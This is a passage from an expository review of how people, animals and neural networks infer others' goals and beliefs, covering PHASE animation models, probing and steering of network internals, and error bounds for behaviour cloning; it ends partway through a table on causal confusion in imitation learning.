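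Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk made the objection more general in the early 2000s. Suppose a chimpanzee avoids food that a dominant rival can see. It may understand that the rival sees the food, or it may have learned that rivals take food their faces have been turned towards. An animal that understands seeing must also notice which way the face is turned, so the simpler rule can always explain its behaviour. Povinelli and Vonk favoured experiments in which the animal has to draw on its own experience. For example, an animal might wear two visors that look equally opaque from outside, though it can see through only one, and then meet someone else wearing each. It has never watched anyone behave in these visors, so it has no learned rule about how their wearers behave.

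Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and colleagues replied that chimpanzees pass many different tests, each of which would need its own behavioural rule, while a single understanding of what others see and want would explain them all. Chimpanzees also distinguish between the intended and unintended outcomes of a person's actions. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the visor test, but with a barrier. Great apes that had found the barrier opaque expected a person behind it to miss an object being moved, and looked towards the place where that person would wrongly search for it. Apes that had found the barrier see-through did not. This is much stronger evidence that apes understand what others see than another success at avoiding a rival would be, because the two groups saw the same behaviour and differed only in what they knew about the barrier.

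### Judging a relationship from positions and contact

Two computer models make the disagreement about human observers more precise. Researchers have tested both on PHASE, a set of 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. In the animations, two agents with eyes move around walls and push or pull circles, and coloured squares in the corners serve as landmarks. The true goals are known because a simulator produced the animations from goals such as "get the pink circle to the yellow landmark".

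Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, built a direct model called SocialGNN. It judges whether two agents are friendly, neutral or adversarial. At each moment it receives a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The points stand for the agents and circles, and each has a position, velocity, angle and size. A line joins any two that are touching. In simplified form, the network computes

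$$e_{ij}^t = \phi(x_i^t, x_j^t, c), \qquad h_t = \text{LSTM}(h_{t-1}, e^t), \qquad P(\text{relationship}) = \text{softmax}(W h_T)$$

Here $x_i^t$ describes item $i$ at time $t$, $c$ gives the positions of the walls and landmarks, and $\phi$ summarises each contact. The LSTM, a recurrent network, combines these summaries over time, and the last step turns its final state into three probabilities. The model has no variable for either agent's goal.

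SocialGNN learned from people's ratings of the videos, and its answers matched those ratings almost as well as people agree with each other. A similar network that received the same measurements as one long list did worse, and adding the contacts to its list didn't help. SocialGNN was also less accurate without the contacts between agents and circles, even though it still had those between the two agents. So organising the scene into items and relations seems to matter a great deal.

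The rival model, SIMPLE, is an inverse planner. Malik and Isik compared how closely each model's pattern of judgements matched people's across the videos. The last two columns show how much of each match the other model does not explain.

| Videos | SocialGNN | SIMPLE | SocialGNN alone | SIMPLE alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to the training videos | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| New layouts and new goals | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

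SIMPLE was also more accurate than SocialGNN on the new layouts and goals, though it needed thousands of times as much computing power. Part of SocialGNN's lead on the familiar videos may come from its training on human ratings, which often differ from the simulator's labels. Of the 296 videos the simulator labelled neutral, most viewers saw 80 as friendly and 120 as adversarial. A network trained on the ratings can learn this tendency, but nothing in a planner would produce it. Some of these viewers were describing real cooperation or conflict, because the simulator counted two agents as neutral when both wanted the blue circle at the green landmark.

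Recognising a friendly relationship is much easier than inferring a goal, because it involves choosing between only three possible answers. An assistant that recognised that two flatmates were cooperating in the kitchen would still have to infer what they were making.

### Simulating both the plan and the push

SIMPLE's hypotheses are much more detailed than SocialGNN's three categories. Each one specifies both agents' goals, whether either wants to help or hinder the other, and how strong they are. For each hypothesis $h$, a planner chooses the agents' actions and a physics engine works out what those actions would do, including collisions and objects too heavy to move. SIMPLE then compares the simulated positions $\hat{s}_t$ with the observed ones $s_t$:

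$$P(h \mid \text{video}) \propto \exp\Big(-\kappa \sum_t \lVert s_t - \hat{s}_t(h) \rVert\Big)\, P(h)$$

The constant $\kappa$, set to 0.05, controls how heavily a mismatch counts. If the total mismatch is 20 for "they are carrying the circle together" and 60 for "they are fighting over it", and the two start out equally likely, the first ends up with a probability of 0.88.

SIMPLE can't simulate every hypothesis because there are far too many, so it starts with 15 based on simple cues, such as an agent moving towards a landmark. It finds a stretch of the video where a simulation went badly wrong, uses the cues in that stretch to propose a replacement, and accepts or rejects it. It repeats this for six rounds. SIMPLE therefore uses visual cues to select what to simulate, even though researchers present it as the alternative to them. This is similar to Csibra and Gergely's suggestion that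 people check quick guesses with slower reasoning.

In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the models on goals as well as relationships. They had 200 people judge 100 of the PHASE videos, choosing each agent's goal from a list of 36. People chose the right goal 78 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for guessing, and the right relationship 89 percent of the time. SIMPLE was the most accurate model, and on goals it did about as well as people in three of the four kinds of scene. Its probabilities correlated with people's goal judgements at 0.82. The correlations were below 0.6 for both SocialGNN, which the researchers had extended to predict goals, and the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judgements of one half of the human participants correlated with those of the other half at 0.92.

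SocialGNN and SIMPLE differed most clearly in scenes where both agents wanted to move the same circle to different landmarks. The agents often ended up in a tug-of-war. In SocialGNN's input, this looks much like cooperation, because two agents are touching one circle and all three are moving together. SocialGNN misclassified the relationship in every such scene. SIMPLE classified 91 percent of these relationships correctly because it could simulate two agents carrying the circle to the same place, and the simulated motion was too smooth to match the video.

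SIMPLE was less successful with the goals, at 59 percent against people's 76. In one video, the green agent steals the blue circle from the red agent to take it to a different landmark. SIMPLE gave high probability to green wanting to keep the circle away from red's landmark. The two goals produce nearly the same movement while both agents hold the circle, but they are very different for value learning. An assistant that made this mistake would treat someone who wanted the last of the tea as wanting to deprive their flatmate of it. Ying and colleagues note that an agent's movements before contact often reveal what it wants, but SIMPLE's frame-by-frame comparison makes poor use of this.

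Representing goals explicitly was not enough for a model to do well. Ying and colleagues also tested an inverse planner without physics, which reduced each scene to statements such as "the red agent is touching the blue circle". When agents pursued independent goals without interfering with each other, the planner recognised the neutral relationship well but named only 35 percent of the goals correctly. It had no information about forces or weights, so it couldn't tell whether an agent was strong enough to push a circle to a landmark. SIMPLE's advantage over SocialGNN may therefore come as much from its model of physics as from its explicit goals. Testing a network with a good model of physics but no explicit goals would help to settle this, but the study didn't include one.

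SIMPLE also had an advantage over the other models because its simulator uses the same kind of planner and physics engine that produced the videos. It therefore came close to inverting the program that made the test. SocialGNN had to learn 36 goals from a training set of 320 videos, or about 18 examples of each goal on average. (Elsewhere the paper gives the training set as 500 videos, which would be all of PHASE, including the test.) SocialGNN's failure on tug-of-war scenes is therefore weak evidence about what a graph network could learn from more data.

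Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a current model, and newer models may well do better, as they did on the object swap. The prompt may also have lowered Gemini's performance. It required probabilities for exactly ten goals and included a sample answer in which the leading goal had a probability of only 0.12 or 0.15, which could have encouraged Gemini to spread probability thinly across the goals.

Malik and Isik also ran SocialGNN on YouTube videos, with lines showing who was looking at whom instead of who was touching what. It beat the other networks but was still far below human performance. They couldn't run SIMPLE on the videos because it needs a simulator of the scene.

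### Looking for the two models in the brain

In February 2026, Malik, Kim and colleagues used brain scans to address the dispute. In *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, they analysed scans of 25 people watching 50 ten-second PHASE videos. They focused on two regions on the right side of the brain. The posterior superior temporal sulcus responds when people see others interact, and the temporoparietal junction is active when people reason about beliefs. The researchers expected SocialGNN to match the first region better and SIMPLE the second.

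For each of the 1,225 pairs of videos, the researchers measured how much a region's responses differed and how much a model's outputs differed, then correlated the two sets of measurements. Both models matched both regions, and each model explained something the other did not, so the results did not show the clear division of labour they had predicted. Both findings held when the researchers excluded the areas where the two regions overlapped.

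An exploratory analysis divided the videos into two-second windows. SocialGNN's match with the brain rose early and then fell, while SIMPLE's grew more gradually. This difference was clear in the region for seeing interactions (p < 0.001) but only a trend in the region for reasoning about beliefs (p = 0.062). The pattern fits a fast visual guess followed by slower inference. But evidence about a relationship also builds up as a video goes on, so brain activity might come to resemble SIMPLE's final answer even if the brain used the same process throughout.

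A correlation of this kind can't show that the brain simulates plans. Malik and colleagues represented SIMPLE by its final probabilities for "friendly", "neutral" and "adversarial", so any process that produced the same probabilities would match the brain equally well, including an amortised network with no planner. When they instead used the distances between SIMPLE's simulated paths and the observed ones, which are closer to its inner workings, the match was significantly worse in both regions. They conclude that these distances are probably a poor way to represent the model. Another possibility is that the brain reaches the same conclusions as SIMPLE by a different process.

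The results also concern relationships more than goals. Participants had to attend to whether the agents were friendly, and adding SIMPLE's goal probabilities did not significantly change the match. The researchers chose videos on which both models' answers resembled people's but followed different patterns. That was a sensible way to separate the models, but the size of each model's separate contribution may not carry over to ordinary scenes.

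Behaviour provides better evidence about what people compute. In the mazes described earlier, people's judgements changed when the rule about keys changed, even though the pictures stayed the same. They must have combined the movement with the rule, whether by planning or through a learned shortcut that takes the rule into account.

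## Whether a predictor holds a goal inside it

Researchers can investigate whether an artificial network with no variable for the goal has learned to encode the goal anyway. They can record every unit's activity as the network processes a scene of moving shapes, then change part of that activity and run the scene again to see whether the prediction changes. Neuroscientists can scan a person's brain while the person watches the same scene, but they can't easily overwrite one pattern of activity and see what the person then predicts.

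### Decoding, steering and transfer

Suppose a network uses observations of the woman in the kitchen to predict what she will do next. Its *activations*, the numbers its units produce, form a list $h$. Researchers can look for her goal in $h$ with three tests, each harder to pass than the last.

In a *decoding* test, a researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to name the goal from the activations. A linear probe computes

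$$P(\text{coffee} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

where the probe learns $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

In a *steering* test, the researcher adds a multiple of $w$ to the activations, so that the probe reads "coffee", and then runs the rest of the network. The network should then predict that the woman will go toward the coffee, whether it is on the left or the right. If it predicts "left" wherever the coffee is, $w$ encodes a direction of movement instead of a goal.

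In a *transfer* test, the same probe and the same change have to work in situations that neither the network nor the probe was trained on, such as a new kitchen.

Decoding alone is weak evidence that a network holds a goal. The network's input often contains enough information to work out the goal, so the probe may be inferring it instead of reading it from the network. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that supervised methods of this kind can leave it unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, in the probe or in both. Training the same probe on the raw input is a useful check. The goal may also coincide with something simpler. On the mornings before the swap, a probe for "tea" would succeed on any network that encodes "left". Even a goal that the network has computed may have no effect on its predictions.

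An early study shows how easily a probe can succeed. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each, then probed each agent's network for the landmarks the others would end up at. The probes were right 50 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and beat guessing from the first step. They also did better on the activations than on the raw input. The networks had no memory, and their input about the other agents gave only current positions, so the probes must have relied on something like which landmark each agent was nearest to.

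Those figures come from training that shuffled the agents' order. Under standard training, the agents developed favourite landmarks. In one run, an agent went to the same landmark in 99 percent of the successful episodes, so a probe could predict its goal without using the activations. Matiisen and colleagues then gave this agent two new partners that each always went to a fixed landmark. The three agents covered all three landmarks in 78 percent of episodes when the partners left the agent's favourite free, and in 5 percent or fewer when they didn't.

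### A Sokoban player's plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond decoding in its study of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network was *model-free*, meaning it had no built-in part for predicting what a move would do, and it learned by trial and error over 250 million moves.

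The researchers guessed what a planner would need to keep track of. For each square of the 8-by-8 board, one label gives the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and another gives the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on what the player does later, so they can't be read directly off the board. Probes that received only the 32 numbers the network holds for one square predicted the labels far better than probes on the raw board did. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to have worked out the plan by itself.

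Together, the decoded labels trace routes from boxes to targets, and these routes improve as the network computes. The network normally runs its layers three times before each move. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, giving the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans predicted the player's later actions more accurately. In some levels, the plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network dropped a short route that would have blocked a corridor. The player started to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when its plans became decodable.

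For the steering test, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the player then solved by the long route.

| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
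| The player's route, with the probe's vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The player's route, with random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route, with the probe's vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's route, with random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied a lot, but the probes' vectors clearly did better. These levels were handmade, while the probes were trained on ordinary ones, so the result involves some transfer. The study also shows decoded plans adapting to extra boxes and to walls that appear or vanish partway through. These are selected examples without a success rate, so we can't tell from them how reliably the plans transfer.

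None of this changed the player's goal. The goal in Sokoban is always to get every box onto a target, and a steering attempt counted as a success only if the player still solved the level. So the study found a *plan* that researchers can read and change, but not a goal that could have been different.

A player also has a strong reason to encode its own plan, because the plan determines its next move. So does the language-model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). Probes recovered the agent's goal location and several of its planned moves as it crossed a grid, but the agent could see the whole grid. An observer has to infer someone else's goal from evidence, and may predict well enough without doing so. Finding that networks encode their own plans is therefore little reason to expect that they encode anyone else's.

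### What networks encode about somebody else

ToMnet encoded its agents' preferences in a vector that its designers had set aside for describing the agent. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) studied a network with no component set aside for describing its partner. The network played a cooking game with partners who differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup, and it learned only from the team's reward. Probes could recover an unfamiliar partner's speeds from the network's memory, and did so more accurately as the game went on. They were much less accurate on a network that couldn't influence which task its partner worked on, and so had less use for the information.

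These are abilities, though, not goals. The network assigned the partner's task itself, so it never had to infer what the partner was trying to do. The evidence also comes from decoding and the network's play, and doesn't include a steering test.

Research on language models has gone further with beliefs than with goals. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses short stories about characters' beliefs. In a typical one, a barista fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. The researchers probed Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that move information between words, for whether a statement about the jug was true and whether the barista believed it. Many heads encoded the truth. Most were no better than guessing on the barista's belief, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80 percent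 accuracy.

Steering Mistral along the direction that the probes had learned for the character's belief barely changed its accuracy on false-belief questions, which went from 33 to 30 percent. Steering along a different direction, for "the character believes this, but it is false", raised that accuracy from 33 to 66 percent but lowered accuracy on true-belief questions from 95 to 85 percent. The same direction also raised false-belief accuracy on questions about what characters would do next, from 30 to 40 percent.

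In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, steering raised the false-belief score from 47 to 74 percent, but the share of stories on which the model got both the true-belief and the false-belief version right only rose from 37 to 38 percent. Steering may mostly have pushed the model towards one kind of answer. Models' representations of other people's beliefs also seem fragile. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they shift with irrelevant changes to the prompt, while representations of the facts are fairly stable.

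Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a larger model, Llama-3-70B, answers questions about characters' beliefs. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model appears to tag every character, container and drink as the first or second mentioned. To answer a question, it uses the tags of the character and the container to find the tag of the right drink, then uses that tag to retrieve the drink's name.

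To test this account, the researchers copied activations from the model's run on one story into its run on another. In the first story, the correct answer was tea, which was the first drink mentioned. The second story mentioned beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. Copying activations from the late layers made the model answer "tea", as expected if those layers held the drink's name. Copying them from somewhat earlier layers made it answer "beer", which was correct for neither story. This is hard to explain unless those layers held the tag "first drink", which refers to beer in the second story. The effect was consistent across 80 stories, all of which the model answered correctly without the copying.

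A similar lookup adds one character's knowledge to another's when the text says the second can see the first. This is strong causal evidence that a network can encode someone else's state of mind. But the stories state who did what and who could see whom, so the model doesn't have to infer anyone's goals from their behaviour.

The closest evidence about other people's goals comes from *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026). In the paper's messages, people share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want either recognition or criticism. The messages in a pair end with the same words, and only the opening reveals what the sender wants. Probes identified the goal perfectly in six open models, even for openings with wording they weren't trained on. A classifier based only on which words appeared did no better than guessing. When the sender merely hinted at the goal, such as by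 mentioning a birthday present or a portfolio, the probes were right 87 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the word-based classifier.

Three of the six models often offered feedback to people who wanted recognition. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, respected the sender's wish 65 percent of the time, and steering raised this to 98 percent. The goal could be decoded perfectly at layer 24, but steering had no clear effect there and began to work at about layer 28. Decoding the goal therefore did not show where that information could change the reply. Kwon cautions that this gap between decoding and steering may be a general feature of steering.

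It is less clear that the change acted like a change of goal. For people who had asked for blunt criticism, steering towards recognition also cut the share of replies with feedback from 77 to 7 percent in one model. The steered model may have inferred that the sender wanted praise, or the steering may have suppressed feedback directly. Kwon argues for the first explanation because the steering direction is nearly unrelated to the direction that separates replies with feedback from those without it, but the estimate of that second direction is noisy. Asking the steered model what the sender wants would be a more direct check.

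The method also did not work on a new pair of goals, wanting support and wanting help with a problem. Probes decoded these goals with 71 to 86 percent accuracy, but random changes affected the replies as much as changes of the same size along the learned direction.

### What a capable agent must know about the world

Richens and colleagues prove what an agent must have learned from how well it performs, without examining its activations. Their agent receives a goal $\psi$ as an input and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can have several stages, such as reaching the cupboard and then the kettle, or offer a choice between sequences of this kind. The agent may make mistakes, but for every goal with up to $n$ stages, its policy $\pi$ must satisfy

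$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi, \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi', \psi)$$

For example, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent. The theorem also assumes a finite world with fixed rules, in which the agent sees everything relevant, has at least two actions and can get from any situation to any other.

Let $p$ be the true probability that a given action leads from one situation to another. Under these assumptions, the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat{p}$ with an error of at most

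$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 for an agent that can handle goals with 51 stages and 0.03 for one that can handle 501.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot at a sticky cupboard door might choose between the door opening on at most 30 of the next 50 tries and the door opening on more than 30. A competent robot chooses the likelier goal, so its choice shows roughly whether the door opens more than 60 percent of the time. Repeating the choice with cutoffs other than 30 narrows the estimate of how often the door opens. The method needs only the agent's actions, much as some methods compute a reward from only a policy's action probabilities.

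A second theorem shows that agents whose goals cover only the immediate result of their next action do not need a world model. In a small experiment with 20 situations, Richens and colleagues recovered the world's rules with low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals. They stress that the first theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

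The theorem implies very little about modelling other people's goals. Its agent receives its own goal as an input, and the proof recovers how the world responds to actions. A robot that reliably achieves goals around the woman must know how likely she is to go left or right, but a tally of her movements in each situation could provide that. If her movements depend on a want that the robot can't see, the theorem's assumption that the robot sees everything relevant fails. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would then have to learn about hidden variables. A network that only predicts what somebody will do next isn't pursuing goals, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

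Inverse planning needs a model of the world as well as a record of behaviour. A sufficiently capable agent already contains such a model, even if nobody built one into it, and this model could still help with inverse planning.

### Adding variables for beliefs and desires

A designer who doesn't want to search a network for goals can build in variables for them. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, did this for simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. From ten past trips, five recent ones and the current path so far, the network estimates a desire vector $\hat{\pi}$ and a belief vector $\hat{b}$, each with one number per place. It then predicts the destination from

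$$\hat{g} = \text{MLP}\big([\hat{\pi},\ \hat{b},\ z_{\text{path}}]\big)$$

where MLP is a small network and $z_{\text{path}}$ summarises the current path. This arrangement is a *bottleneck*, because past trips can affect the prediction only through the desires and beliefs. The matched comparison network learns from the same labels for desires and beliefs, but predicts the destination directly from its summaries of the trips. The table shows how often each model named the right destination for new pedestrians with unfamiliar patterns of belief.

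| Model | After half the path | After the full path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current path only | 27.5% | 43.8% |
| Past trips added | 28.3% | 41.5% |
| Labels for beliefs and desires added, no bottleneck | 28.8% | 44.9% |
| The same labels, with the bottleneck | 38.0% | 55.9% |
| Explicit planner given the true movement rule | 39.8% | 94.2% |

The labels alone helped only a little, while the bottleneck added 11 percentage points on the full path. The planner's lead over the networks comes almost entirely from the second half of the walk. The planner models pedestrians as taking nearly the shortest route, so the end of the path is almost enough to identify the destination. The networks average over the whole path, which gives less weight to the final position.

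Steering works well for desires. When the researchers replaced a new pedestrian's desires with an equal liking for every place of one kind, such as places to eat, the predicted probability of going to one of those places rose by about 33 percentage points on average. The desire vector also ranks all 24 places, which is closer to what value learning needs than a single favourite.

The results for beliefs were different. In the simulator, nobody sets out for a place they think is closed, so marking the destination as closed should reduce its probability to zero. For new pedestrians, it fell by only 2.4 percentage points on average. Removing the belief vector changed accuracy by less than one point on the ordinary tests. An explicit variable labelled "belief" can evidently also fail a steering test if the rest of the network has learned to make little use of it.

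The network was also bad at identifying false beliefs. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the false beliefs it found with how many of its guesses were right, was 33 percent. Its overall accuracy was 76 percent. A model that always answered "open" would score at least 79 percent, because no pedestrian thought more than 5 of the 24 places were closed, though its F1 would be zero. Part of the difficulty is that a pedestrian who avoids a café may think it is closed or may just not like it. Doering and colleagues found that false beliefs were easier to identify when the simulator supplied more of them.

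Training also required every pedestrian's true desires and beliefs, which the simulator could provide but records of real people's movements do not. The researchers suggest substitutes. If people change their route only after a transport operator announces a disruption, for example, the change is a clue to what they believe. The researchers also suggest treating the places people visit as revealed preferences, which would stand in for their desires. A network trained that way would treat the half-asleep woman's trip to the coffee as evidence that she wanted coffee.

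## How behaviour cloning works and where it fails

In behaviour cloning, a network predicts a person's next action and then takes that action itself. This creates a problem that forecasting doesn't have, because the network's own actions determine its next input.

Suppose engineers want a kitchen robot to make tea as the woman does. They record her on many mornings. For each batch of recorded situations, the training program computes the *log loss*, which is the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the actions she took. This term is 0 for an action to which the network gave a probability of 1, and 4.6 for one to which it gave 0.01. The program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to the next batch. After many passes through the data, the engineers test the network on mornings they had held back. If it predicts her actions well, they let it control the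 robot.

The robot never moves during this loop. The trained policy, or *clone*, can therefore do well on the held-back mornings and still fail in the kitchen. It may get into situations the recordings don't cover, may have learned the wrong cause of the woman's actions, or may copy her mistakes.

### Situations the recordings don't cover

The robot stops half a step short of the shelf, in a spot where the woman never stood. The recordings contain no action taken from that spot, so the robot's next move may take it even further from anything she did.

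Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps. The demonstrator follows the policy $\pi^*$, and the clone $\pi$ chooses a different action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations on the demonstrator's path. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

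Until its first slip, the clone is in the same situations as the demonstrator, so the error rate measured in training still applies. If that rate is $\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$, the probability that the first slip happens at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After a slip, the proof assumes the worst, which is a cost of 1 at every remaining step and so at most $T$ in total. The extra cost is therefore at most

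$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \cdot T = T \cdot T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$$

because the $\varepsilon_t$ average $\varepsilon$ and so add up to $T\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100. That is the worst possible total, so the bound guarantees nothing for a clone that is right 99 percent of the time. A clone with that error rate can do this badly. If it errs only on the first step and can't recover, it can incur the full cost at all 100 steps. If it instead has a 1 percent chance of erring at each step, and again can't recover, the expected cost is about 37. If it could return to the path immediately after each error, the expected cost would be only about 1.

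DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, provides the missing data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start with an ordinary clone and let it act. The demonstrator then labels each situation the clone reached, giving the action they would have taken. The program adds these labelled situations to the data and trains a new clone on everything collected so far. After several rounds, it keeps the clone that did best in validation.

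A clone whose error rate is $\varepsilon$ on its *own* path satisfies a better bound:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. The bound follows from comparing runs in which the clone acts for the first few steps and the demonstrator finishes the task. Extending the clone's turn by one step changes the total only if the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator at that step, and then by at most $u$. Extending it $T$ times, from no steps to the whole task, adds at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u = 2$ and the same numbers as before, the bound is 2 instead of 100.

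The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the robot drops the only jar of tea, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. The error rate may also be higher on the clone's path than on the demonstrator's, because the clone meets a wider variety of situations. DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros.

DAgger avoids the quadratic growth in errors without inferring a goal, using only labels that are actions, such as "step right". The growth therefore comes from training only on the demonstrator's path, and gives little reason to think that a system needs goals. However, the labels only help in the environment where the demonstrator gave them. If the woman moves to a new kitchen, she has to correct the robot again, whereas a correct reward function would still apply.

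### When longer tasks are harder to clone

Later work showed that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth even without corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed clones trained with the log loss. Here $J$ is the expected total reward rather than cost, and $R$ is the most reward a run can earn. Training chooses among $|\Pi|$ policies using $n$ complete demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone $\hat\pi$ satisfies

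$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound, so with a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the clone falls short by at most 14 percent of $R$ whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. The bound is more useful for showing how the shortfall scales than for planning a dataset, since a large network can represent far more than a million policies.

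The proof bounds the clone's loss over a whole run instead of at each step. The clone loses nothing in a run where it never departs from the demonstrator's choices, and at most $R$ in any other run, so its expected loss is at most $R$ times the probability that it departs at all. An error rate of 1 percent per step can mean a departure in 63 percent of 100-step runs. The log loss summed over a run is low only if the clone gives the entire run a high probability, so minimising it limits how often the clone departs.

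The guarantee requires a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same situation, and the demonstrator's policy must be among the candidates. How the shortfall grows with the length of the task also depends on how rewards arrive and whether the clone uses the same parameters at every step:

| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
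| Total capped, however long the task | No growth | In proportion to $T$ |
| Up to 1 at every step | In proportion to $T$ | In proportion to $T^2$ |

Most modern networks belong in the middle column. For these, Foster and colleagues prove that methods like DAgger can't improve on the bound in general, though corrections may still help in practice, such as when no candidate policy matches the demonstrator. If the demonstrator's choices are partly random, the shortfall shrinks more slowly with extra data, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$ when there is a reward at every step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clones did no worse on longer tasks once rewards were scaled to the length of the task.

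This analysis relies on the clone matching the demonstrator's action *exactly*. That is possible when the actions are words or button presses, but a clone that chooses steering angles may come very close every time and never match. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that these small differences can compound much faster than $T^2$. They construct problems in which the error in use is at least proportional to

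$$1.05^{T}\varepsilon$$

until it reaches a cap. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error achievable on the demonstrator's path. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. Even systems that seem safe can behave like this. In these problems, the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly, both when nobody acts and when the demonstrator is in control.

A simplified example shows how the errors grow. Let $x_t$ be the clone's distance from the demonstrator's path and $u_t$ its correction, and suppose

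$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.1\,x_t + u_t$$

The sign is fixed, but the demonstrations don't reveal it because they never leave the path. Close to the path, any smooth policy makes a correction of roughly $u_t = kx_t$, so each step multiplies the distance by $k + 1.1$ or $k - 1.1$, depending on the sign. No choice of $k$ makes both factors smaller than 1 in size. With $k = -1$, for example, the factors are 0.1 and −2.1, so the same correction shrinks the distance to a tenth with one sign and more than doubles it with the other. In the full construction, the system would be stable if the policy did nothing, but a smooth policy that copies the demonstrator on the path can't do nothing just beside it.

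The result applies to learners that have no information about how the system responds, can't try actions on it, and return a smooth policy that depends only on the current situation. The policy may add random noise, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the situation. Simchowitz and colleagues tested cloning on one of these systems and found that its error in use went up during training even as its error on held-back data went down. The growth disappeared when the policy chose several actions at a time and carried them out without new observations in between, a common robotics technique called action chunking. They also prove that ordinary cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the path. If the system can be unstable, though, there are problems on which the error grows like $2^T$ for *every* method that learns only from demonstrations.

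The researchers built these worst cases to be difficult. The walking robot in Foster's experiments also had continuous actions, and its clones showed no such growth. More importantly for value learning, the bounds also cover IRL methods that can't practise on the system. Sun and van der Schaar make the same point about fixed data in general. Without further interaction, neither imitation nor IRL can explore behaviour absent from the demonstrations. A robot that has inferred that the woman wants tea still has to learn which way to move its arm when it starts to miss the jar.

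### A symptom of braking

Giving a clone more information can make it perform worse. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict braking in the recordings very well from the light alone. On the road, it brakes only when the light is on, and the light stays off because it hasn't braked. A clone that can't see the dashboard has to learn to watch for pedestrians. This kind of failure, where the clone relies on something that accompanies an action instead of what causes it, is called *causal confusion*. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

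The dashboard example is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also report a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two clones with the same design learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
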